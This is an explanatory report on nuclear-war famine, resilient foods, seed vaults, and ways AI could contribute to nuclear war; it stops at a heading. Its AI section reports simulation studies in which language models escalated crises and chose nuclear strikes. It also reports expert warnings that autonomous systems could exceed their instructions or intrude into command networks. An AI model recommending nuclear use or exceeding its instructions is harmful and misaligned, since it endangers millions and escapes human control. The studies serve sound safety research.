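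It also argued that some past studies assumed wars that were too large. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia's US–Russia war. If those warheads hit similar targets and produced the same average soot per weapon, they would still put about 68 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, more than in any of Xia's India–Pakistan cases.

Preparing for the famine can make sense even for someone who finds the Los Alamos result more convincing. In the largest war in Xia's study, the explosions kill 360 million people and the famine kills 5.3 billion. If such a war had more than about a 7% chance of causing that famine, the famine would account for more expected deaths than the explosions.

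The United Nations is preparing its own assessment, its first since 1988. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted to create an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The UN named the panel's 21 members in July 2025. They include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, a co-author of the 2007 study, so the panel includes both sides of the soot dispute. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), the panel's chair described three working groups, one on physical effects, one on people and farming, and one on economies and government. Unlike the National Academies, the panel will cover radiation. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection from an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, indicates that the panel was still working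 in November 2026. Its final report is due at the General Assembly in 2027.

### Why the famine alone would probably not end humanity

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and the forecasting tournament's figures suggest the same. Even in the largest war Xia modeled, the surviving harvests could feed about 1.4 billion people at the end of the second year. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, 1.4 million people would remain, hundreds of times the few thousand that geneticists think a population needs in the long run.

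The losses would also be uneven. If countries kept their livestock as usual, Russia, China and the United States would lose about 99% of their food calories in that war, and India would lose 67%. Australia would do better because its people rely heavily on wheat, which in the model grows there about as well as before or better. The cold would last about a decade and be worst in the first few years, so survivors could eventually farm again in places that had become too cold.

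The figure of 1.4 billion is still not a forecast of survivors, because it covers only two years and the worst harvests come in the third and fourth. It also assumes that farmers have fuel and fertiliser and that governments distribute the food. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper published in October 2026 by the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance that overwhelm governments. If industry never recovered, the survivors' descendants could still die out generations later.

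The famine could also lead to further war. The National Academies committee thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, so starving states could still have thousands of warheads. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand, and armed governments might want the farmland there.

The third route is a second disaster during the cold years. Hunger weakens resistance to infection, so an epidemic would be deadlier than usual. An eruption the size of Tambora's in 1815, which the world survived, would cut harvests again after people had eaten their reserves. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely any of these routes is.

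## Foods that can be produced when crops fail

The number of people who starve in a sunlight-reduction scenario depends partly on how fast survivors can change what they grow and eat. Much of the research on this comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies resilient foods, meaning foods that people could quickly produce more of when ordinary farming fails. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a dozen of them. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) combines the most promising ones in a model of the world food system. ALLFED campaigns for this kind of preparation and funded both papers, so independent checks would be useful.

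The food system has more spare capacity than the famine figures suggest. In a normal year, farms grow about 5,500 kilocalories of crops per person per day, and Rivers and colleagues take 2,100 as the minimum a person needs. Livestock eat about 2,000 of the 5,500, and about 800 go to making biofuel. The crops used for biofuel alone contain about twice the calories lost in the smallest India–Pakistan war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and feed and biofuel together roughly match the loss in the largest. New foods matter most after a US–Russia war, when about 90% of the harvest fails.

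### What people could eat in the first year

Stored food is available at once. Rivers and colleagues estimate that in May, when the war in their model begins, the world holds enough grain, sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil to feed everyone for about 12 months, before subtracting waste. García Martínez and colleagues cite an older estimate of about six months. Some estimates are low partly because analysts add up each country's stocks at their yearly low, although the lows fall in different months. The 12-month figure leaves out food in homes and shops, but it includes a reserve that traders normally never use up.

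Food waste would also fall quickly. Between 24% and 29% of food is now wasted after harvest. Economists estimate that each doubling of food prices cuts waste by households and shops by 64%, so if prices tripled, total waste would fall to between 6% and 10% of food. The rest is spoilage in storage and transport, and preventing it takes silos and refrigeration that poor countries can't build quickly.

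Crops now used for biofuel could become available as food within about six months. In 2022 the United States turned enough maize into ethanol to supply the calories of 600 million people, yet all its biofuels provide only about 5% as much energy as its petroleum. Laws in the United States and elsewhere require a fixed volume of biofuel even when harvests are poor. García Martínez and colleagues suggest suspending the requirement when food prices are very high, which would free up grain as a reserve does, without the need for storage.

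Redirecting animal feed to people would take longer. A chicken needs about 8 kcal of feed for each kcal of meat, and cattle need more than 30. But slaughterhouses can't work much faster than they do now (Rivers and colleagues assume about 10%), so the quickest way to free up grain is to stop breeding animals for meat. Cattle could still eat grass and straw, and their milk might supply 8.5% of the world's calories. That depends on whether Holsteins, the most common dairy breed in many regions, can stay productive on straw, which nobody has established.

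### Seaweed, hardier crops and greenhouses

Workers farm seaweed by hanging it from ropes between buoys, usually in sheltered water near the shore, and need little experience to do it. In the model, construction starts after one month and adds 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day. That would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the industry's 2016 rate. The world produces enough plastic for this but has too few machines to twist it into rope.

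Jehn and others found that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie demand in less than a year. People could eat only part of that, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. Rivers and colleagues therefore cap seaweed at 10% of the diet. Producing that much would cost $0.50 or less per dry kilogram, or roughly $0.45 for a day's calories. Drying accounts for about half the cost and would be harder in a cold, damp climate.

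Farmers could also switch to crops that tolerate cold, mostly in the tropics, where much of the land would stay free of frost during the growing season. Potatoes would expand from 1.7% to 14% of the world's food cropland, and wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet would also take up more land. The switch would start to raise harvests after about ten months, and in the coldest year they would be 17% of normal rather than 11%.

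The main bottleneck is planting stock. Farmers grow potatoes from tubers, so an eightfold expansion would use up tubers that hungry people could eat. Many farmers would also be growing these plants for the first time. The estimate comes from a simplified crop model that assumes plenty of nitrogen fertiliser and leaves out damage from ultraviolet light. *Nuclear war would cripple Earth's food supply* (2025), a news report on modelling at Penn State University, indicates that ultraviolet light could increase the worst loss of maize from 80% to 87%. The team found that faster-growing, cold-tolerant maize would raise yields by at most 10%, far less than the 54% that Rivers and colleagues expect from changing crops. It suggests stockpiling kits of suitable seed.

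Greenhouses made of plastic sheet over wooden frames would keep crops a few degrees warmer. Builders could begin after two months. In the model, the greenhouses eventually cover 190 million hectares, compared with 1.3 million in 2019, and crops inside them yield 44% more than crops outside. Factory capacity for plastic film and the high cost per unit of food would limit their use. It is also unclear whether the plastic would block too much of the remaining sunlight.

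García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that greenhouses could supply about 30% of the world's food after the first year. That looks optimistic, because 190 million hectares of greenhouses would have to yield about 86% as many calories per hectare as the world's cropland does today, and the assumptions in the Rivers model imply only about 24% on average land. Greenhouses on the best tropical land would do better.

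### Sugar from wood and protein from gas

Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. Factories can break the chain into sugar with enzymes or acid. Paper mills already pulp wood, so Rivers and colleagues assume that two-thirds of the world's paper mills would switch to making sugar, with conversion starting two months after the war. A day's calories would cost between $0.43 and $0.91. All the timber and crop residues that people harvest in a year could yield enough sugar to meet the world's calorie needs, but the speed of converting the mills would limit production. Sugar has no protein, fat or vitamins, although factories can feed it to microbes that make some of those.

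Certain bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Operators would feed them gas, oxygen and nutrients in large tanks, then dry the cells into a protein-rich powder. According to *Methane Single Cell Protein*, factories could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years. Gas that companies now burn off, release or pump back underground could cover most of it. The powder would cost $3 to $5 per dry kilogram in shops. García Martínez and colleagues put a day's protein at 15 to 25 cents but a full day's calories at $1.65 to $2.81, so it makes sense to eat the powder mainly for protein. Construction would be the main limit on production, because the factories would be new chemical plants with high upfront costs.

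Other bacteria grow on hydrogen, which factories can make from water and electricity. This process turns more than 10% of the electricity into food energy, compared with about 2% for algae grown under lamps. It might suit a country with hydroelectric or nuclear power, but it would be less suitable for one that relies on wind and sun, because a severe loss of sunlight could cut combined wind and solar output by up to 59%.

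*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines an even harder case, in which the United States has no crops, fish or imports and must start making food industrially before its stocks run out. The paper focuses on the United States because the country has diverse industry and much more stored food per person than most. Most other countries would have less time to build the factories and fewer of the parts needed to build them.

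Some popular suggestions would contribute much less. Mushrooms grow in the dark on dead wood, but the 2021 world harvest contained only about 0.2% of the calories people need, and mushrooms take a lot of labour and energy to produce per calorie. Protein pressed from leaves could help in villages without industry. Estimates of how many people Nigeria could feed this way from crop residues range from 4 million to 18 million, and the higher figure is probably an upper limit because some leaves are toxic. There are enough deep-sea fish to feed everyone for about two years, but fishing for them often loses money.

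### A calorie budget for the coldest year

The figures above allow a rough food budget for the coldest year after a US–Russia war. It assumes that 7.7 billion people share all food equally, that stored food lasts 53 months (the period when supplies are shortest in the Rivers model), and that the greenhouses stand on average land.

| Source | kcal per person per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crops that farmers grow now | 605 | 11% of 5,500 |
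| Gain from cold-tolerant crops | 330 | Harvest rises to 17% of normal |
| Gain from greenhouses | 55 | 44% more on 13% of the land |
| Stored food | 475 | 12 months' supply over 53 months |
| Milk from grass and straw | 180 | 8.5% of needs |
| Seaweed | 210 | 10% of needs |
| Fish | 25 | Today's 35, less 29% |
| Total | 1,880 | |
| Waste of 8% | −150 | |
| Left to eat | 1,730 | |

That is 370 kcal short of the minimum. Allowing for waste, sugar from wood and protein from gas would have to supply about 400 kcal, or a fifth of each person's diet. According to García Martínez and colleagues' figures, enough methane protein to meet the world's protein needs would also supply 20% to 33% of its calories. That would close the gap, but the factories might not reach that output until after the coldest year, so sugar from converted paper mills would have to make up the shortfall until then.

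If people ate all the stored food in the first year instead of rationing it, the shortfall would more than double, to about 810 kcal. The budget leaves out meat from slaughtered herds and doesn't subtract the hundreds of millions of people the explosions would kill, so the true shortfall would be somewhat smaller if everything else went to plan. Any break in fertiliser supplies would make it larger.

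### What happens when trade stops

A world total doesn't show which countries would have the food, so Rivers and colleagues ran their model in two ways, once with the whole world sharing its food and once with each country relying on its own. They took crop loss estimates from Xia and colleagues and simulated production month by month for ten years. Each percentage below is the share of people who could eat 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

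| Measures in place (each row adds to the one above) | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Not reported |
| Less waste; biofuel stops after 6 months and feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food and meat | 37% | Not reported |
| People come before livestock and biofuel from the start | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

If trade stopped, managing existing food better would raise the share of people fed from 15% to 51%, and all the resilient foods together would add another 17 points. About 2.5 billion people would still go hungry. With trade, the resilient foods add 40 points and there is enough for everybody. Trade and resilient foods reinforce each other because a country with gas fields and paper mills can make more food than it needs, but must export the surplus for it to help anyone else.

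Nigeria harvests late in the year and holds few stocks, so in the model it would run short within the first six months, before most resilient foods arrived. In general, rationing gives the new foods time to make a difference. Without rationing, they add only 11 points when trade has stopped.

Rivers and colleagues call their results an upper bound on survival because they leave out fighting, migration, hoarding by households and the loss of power or transport. Their "trade" case is also generous, because it assumes that poor countries can draw on a shared world food supply as much as rich ones. Jehn and others studied the real network of exporters in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (2025) and found that many countries would lose between 50% and 100% of their food imports in a sunlight-reduction scenario. Even with open borders, those countries would have to find new suppliers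 in places that could still grow a surplus, such as Argentina and Australia.

### What people have tested

Most of these foods already exist. Growers produced 35 million tonnes of wet seaweed in 2019. Several factories in Europe make leaf protein, and companies are testing microbial protein as animal feed. Potatoes and wheat grow in cool tropical highlands.

The speed of the expansion exists only in models. Seaweed farming in one part of the South China Sea grew from 0.13 to 1,500 hectares in eleven years, which is impressive but nowhere near 2,100 square kilometres a day. García Martínez and colleagues still list these as work to be done:

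- converting a paper mill to sugar production;
- building a methane protein plant as fast as possible, with crews working around the clock;
- growing relocated crops under the dim, cold conditions of a nuclear winter;
- having large numbers of farmers switch to an unfamiliar crop at once.

Rivers and colleagues think their production estimates for resilient foods depend on $30 million to $300 million of prior research and pilot projects. The estimates therefore assume preparation, and anyone applying them to today's world should discount them. ALLFED reports that it did both research and pilots in 2025, but the flagship work in its own review of the year is mainly papers, on subjects such as seaweed and food made with electricity.

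### Plans and stockpiles

Researchers have written the most detailed national plans. ALLFED and a Spanish-speaking partner organisation drafted one for Argentina. After a US–Russia war, Argentina could not feed its people if it kept its meat and biofuel industries as they are, but it could feed nearly four times its population if it stopped using crops for both. A plan for New Zealand covers fuel, water and communications as well as food. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand's present frost-resistant crops would supply only 29% of the food energy its people need in a severe nuclear winter, but wheat and carrots grown on 38% of its cropland would be enough for a reduced diet. One researcher has called for similar preparations in Norway.

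Governments mostly plan for shorter emergencies. Finland holds enough grain to last its population nine months, according to GZERO Media's *For Europe, food security becomes national security*, and the European Union has recommended that households keep 72 hours of supplies. In October 2026 the British government advised people to store three days of food and water, according to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026). Three days of tinned food is sensible preparation for a storm or cyberattack. Even Finland's reserve, spread over 53 months, would supply only about a sixth of a normal ration. But reserves are most useful while people bring in other foods, and Finland's would give them most of a year to do that.

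### Would it work in a real war?

The most common doubt is that governments would hoard food. Some have done so in much milder crises, restricting rice exports in 2007 and 2008 and banning food exports early in the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If a few large exporters closed their borders, most others could follow. Rivers and colleagues reply that countries are more likely to export if they know they can produce more, and that some might send food early in return for food later. They also want governments to sign trade agreements beforehand, but nobody could enforce such an agreement against a government with a hungry population. The better reply is that much of the benefit doesn't depend on trade, because rationing and feeding people before livestock more than triple the share of people who eat even when every border is closed.

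Markets would make some of these changes without government action. High prices would reduce waste and make it unprofitable to turn maize into fuel. During the Second World War, British, Belgian and Dutch farmers moved from livestock and cash crops to staples. But Rivers and colleagues expect that markets alone would take 6 to 12 months to redirect biofuel and feed crops, and acting from the start adds 14 percentage points when trade has stopped. Under market prices, food also goes to whoever can pay. In wartime Britain, government rationing and price controls helped the poorest eat better than before the war. And few companies would pay now to test a factory that may never have a customer. However, *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) reports that only a quarter of 77 states surveyed acted to increase supply when food prices soared in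 2008. Measures that protect one country can also shift the losses to others.

The strongest objection is that the war would destroy the factories. Sugar and microbial protein matter most outside the tropics, where the ground would freeze, and the countries most likely to fight are there too. None of Rivers and colleagues' results account for bombed paper mills or a failed power grid. Seaweed and leaf protein need far less industry, and *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* suggests both as possible foods for a world that has lost its industry. Mills in countries that stayed out of the war might still work, but only if they could get parts and power.

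A huge volcanic eruption would leave most of the world's factories standing, so the industrial foods would be more likely to work than after a nuclear war. But war is probably the more likely cause of a long loss of sunlight. Rivers and colleagues cite estimates of about 1% a year for nuclear war and about 0.01% a year for a supervolcanic eruption, though the figure for war includes wars too small to cause a severe winter. Planners would do best to start with measures that need no new factories, such as rationing, flexible biofuel rules and stores of cold-tolerant seed.

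## How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

AI could help to start a nuclear war without any AI system being hostile to people. Much of the harm would come from famine, which after a large war could kill far more people than the explosions. Rationing, storing hardy seed and feeding people before livestock would help in the same way whether the war began with a faulty warning, a hacked network or a deliberate decision. Food measures are therefore among the few defences against an AI-related catastrophe that work whatever the AI system was trying to do, unless it goes on to attack the survivors and their farms.

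### Bad warnings and hurried advice

A country that detects incoming missiles may have only minutes to launch its own before it loses them. Its officers must judge from satellite and radar data whether the attack is real. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a Cold War case in which a flock of geese was mistaken for a Soviet bombing raid. AI could reduce such errors by comparing data from more sensors, or it could make a confident mistake that nobody has time to check.

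Most alarms from even an excellent warning system would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the true chance of a surprise attack is one in 10,000 a year, about 97% of its alarms will be false. Officers who understand this will hesitate to act on an alarm, but others might trust it because they have seen similar software do well in other work.

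So far, the US military has used AI mostly for non-nuclear work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The New Republic is more worried about "left of launch" operations, in which software would predict an enemy missile launch and commanders could then disable the missiles before they leave the ground. The magazine argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that such predictions could encourage pre-emptive strikes. A prediction is weaker evidence than a radar track, since the enemy may never have planned to fire. An attack on its missiles would then look to the enemy like the start of a nuclear war.

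A government might also automate the launch decision on purpose. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They gave more than 100 serving British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. When a machine controlled the strike, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to favour backing down. Many people's answers did not change, and the sample of MPs was small, but the result suggests that governments have a reason to automate their threats or pretend to have done so.

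### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Deterrence depends on each side knowing that some of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because they are hard to find. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of destroying all four is then one in 10,000. If the chance for each submarine rises to nine in ten, the chance of destroying all four rises to about two in three. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one advance in sensing could expose every submarine at once.

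AI might provide that advance by picking faint traces out of huge amounts of sensor data. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms-control officials, treats "transparent" oceans as a future possibility, so this route is more speculative than bad warnings. The evidence is better on land, where the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. That does not show that AI could find every missile truck in a country as large as Russia or China. But even the fear of being found could be dangerous, because a government that suspects a rival can locate its submarines has a reason to fire early in a crisis, or to let submarine captains fire without orders.

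### Intrusions into nuclear command systems

An intruder in a nuclear command network could block orders, forge them or feed false data to warning systems. Even an intrusion that does no damage is dangerous, because the side that discovers it may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. If an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion, that side may also not know whether anyone ordered it.

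The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that American and Chinese specialists discussed this problem before talks between their governments in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warned that such a system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The government under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had intended the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University said that automated exchanges between attackers and defenders could escalate too quickly for people to step in.

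*Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, describes proposals to keep launch systems physically separate from any network that runs analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through one-way links, with a human operator at each. This would protect the launch controls better than the people using them, who could still receive false data through the links.

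### Sabotage, preventive strikes and war over the AI race

Governments might also fight over AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would see its survival at stake if a rival came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The rival might lose control of it, or keep control and dominate everyone else, so the threatened state would try to disable the project first, by covert sabotage, a cyberattack or a physical strike. Every major power would expect this, so none could safely pursue a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

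The case for MAIM rests partly on a prediction that states would behave this way even if nobody recommended it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race, but objects that the standoff could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could only threaten a missile strike, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. The risk of escalation therefore depends heavily on whether covert sabotage stays possible, and developers have strong reasons to make it harder.

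Another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that satellites can see a missile launch, but a rival would have to guess how far a country had progressed towards superintelligence inside its data centres. A government that thought it had only months left to act would be tempted to attack early. The country under attack could not be sure that the missiles heading for its data centre carried conventional warheads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves expect extreme escalation if the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, and they say the worst foreseeable outcome is that everyone dies.

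The AI race could also lead to war without an attack on any AI project. The great powers might fight over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, or a government that expected to fall behind might use force in an older dispute while it still could. AI would be one of several causes of such a war, so its contribution would be hard to estimate.

### Language models in simulated crises

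Several research teams have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models, all now old, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, some in sudden jumps. Nuclear actions made up about 7% of the total for GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, and at most 0.21% for the four models with safety training. Two of those four, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, never took a nuclear action.

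*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with one small model. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because they tested one model in one scenario, and escalation still increased over the 14 days. If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt can halve escalation, a carelessly written prompt might increase it.

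Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games they played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

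At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. (Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts, and the press has quoted the figure in both senses.) All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

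GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story, because they appeared only in particular scenarios. Even so, a test without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it would be in a real crisis.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a crisis with a single decision. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory with no possibility of retaliation. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the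 40% to 93%.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to ask eight AI models how they would advise real countries in 76 crises, putting each question to each model five times. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

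| Study | What the model did | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played eight nations for 14 days | 0–0.21% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Payne | Played one of two leaders for up to 40 turns | 64–86% of games, depending on the model |
| Touchent | Made one move with victory guaranteed | 0–100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
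| Jensen and colleagues | Answered one multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

### What simulations can show about real commands

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and at least 93% of Touchent's runs, but chose to use them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These figures measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. Still, the gap is so wide that none of them can serve as an estimate of what a model would do in a real nuclear command, because the results depend too much on the rules. Touchent's models were told to win and had no reason to fear retaliation, and Payne's played fictional states in a game that someone had to win.

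The four studies also did not measure how much a model's advice would influence the people making decisions. This matters because in a real crisis a model would probably be one source of advice among many, and a president or general would decide. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials under pressure might follow a model's advice with hardly any thought, which would in effect put the model in charge. They also note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models were. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison.

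The simulations give better evidence that a model's advice is unstable. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and have no way of knowing that the answer might change. Asking several times is an easy precaution, but consistent advice can also be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

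### Promises to keep people in control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle together in November 2024, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step.

The promise covers only the final decision to launch. A false warning, a program that finds submarines, an intrusion into a command network or a strike on a data centre could each lead to war even if a person makes that decision. Jiang therefore wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the term for different degrees of automation. He also wants them to rule out autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. After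 Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported.

Wider agreement has been harder to reach. Pravda.Ru says that the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, but that the nuclear-armed states all declined to support the resolution, citing its vague wording. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* says that China has little incentive to join a replacement, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

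Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the presidents set no time frame and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the declaration does not mention AI, although Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were discussing human control of nuclear weapons on the sidelines. Any agreement on AI would be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software.

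### A worked chain from AI to famine

The expected number of deaths that food measures would avert in AI-related nuclear wars is

deaths averted = W × A × F × D

where

- W is the chance of a nuclear war in a given period, here ten years;
- A is the share of that chance attributable to AI;
- F is the chance that such a war causes a famine;
- D is the number of deaths that food measures would avert in that famine.

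If AI multiplies the risk of war by *m*, then A is 1 − 1/*m*. The two sets of inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Input | Low | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1% | 10% | The high value is about 1% a year, the estimate that Rivers and colleagues cite. The low value is a tenth of it. |
| A | 5% | 30% | These are guesses. They mean that AI raises the risk of war by about 5% or 43%. |
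| F | 10% | 50% | These are guesses that reflect the dispute over soot and the chance that a war stays small. |
| D | 100 million | 2 billion | The low value is about 40% of the people left without food in Xia and colleagues' smallest war. The high value is about 70% of those whom better use of existing food could feed after a US–Russia war with no food trade. |
| Deaths averted | 5,000 | 30 million | W × A × F × D |

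The high result is 6,000 times the low one, which is too wide a range to guide a budget. The range could be even wider, because AI might prevent more false alarms than it causes, which would make A negative. F and D should describe the wars that AI makes more likely, which may not be typical nuclear wars. False alarms are especially dangerous between the United States and Russia, whose arsenals could also cause the worst famine, so average values of F and D could be too low.

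Leaving out A gives the benefit of food measures against nuclear wars from every cause, which is 100,000 deaths prevented with the low inputs and 100 million with the high ones. A government deciding whether to prepare for famine needs only that total. But A matters to someone choosing between food measures and other ways of reducing harm from AI.

Keeping AI out of warning systems, or stopping a race that might end in a preventive strike, would reduce A itself. It would also save people who would otherwise die in the explosions or starve despite the food measures. But either step requires the nuclear powers to cooperate. Argentina, for example, has no say over the software in American or Russian warning systems, but it can plan to stop using its crops for cattle feed and biofuel if a war begins.

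## Seed vaults, knowledge archives and rebuilding after a collapse

Survivors of a famine or a pandemic would still need seed to plant and the skills to replace what they had lost. The best-known seed store is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain halfway between the Norwegian mainland and the North Pole. It holds duplicate seeds from the world's genebanks, which keep many varieties of each crop for breeders and researchers.

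### How the Svalbard vault works

Genebanks dry their seeds, seal them in airtight aluminium pouches and ship them in boxes to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which staff normally open three times a year. According to the vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*, nobody in Svalbard opens the boxes, the genebank that sent them still owns the seeds, and only that genebank can ask for them back.

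In June 2026 the Svalbard vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). At an average of 500 seeds per sample, the vault holds roughly 700 million seeds.

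The vault can't store some important crops. NordGen, the Nordic genebank that runs it, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the seeds of coffee, cocoa, coconut and mango would die if dried and frozen, and that potatoes and bananas rarely or never make seeds. The vault therefore could not supply tubers for the eightfold expansion of potato farming that food modellers propose for a nuclear winter.

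Cooling machinery keeps the Svalbard seed vault's chambers at −18 °C. The surrounding permafrost is only 3 to 4 degrees below zero, according to the Norwegian government's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is blasted into the rock base*, so without electricity the chambers would slowly warm to about that temperature. By a common rule of thumb, a dry seed's life halves for every 5.6 °C of warming, so a seed that would last 300 years at −18 °C would last about 50 at the permafrost's temperature. The rule comes from tests above freezing and may exaggerate the loss in frozen seed.

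Seeds age even when the cooling works. Each genebank keeps seed from the same harvest at home and tests whether it still germinates. When too little does, the genebank grows a new crop and sends fresh seed to the vault. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* warns that parts of the collection are getting old and that replacing them will be crucial in the coming years. NordGen has also started a 100-year experiment with 14 crops, but staff will not test the first samples until 2030. After a collapse there might be nobody to test or replace the seed, and the collection would gradually die.

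### What the vault has done so far

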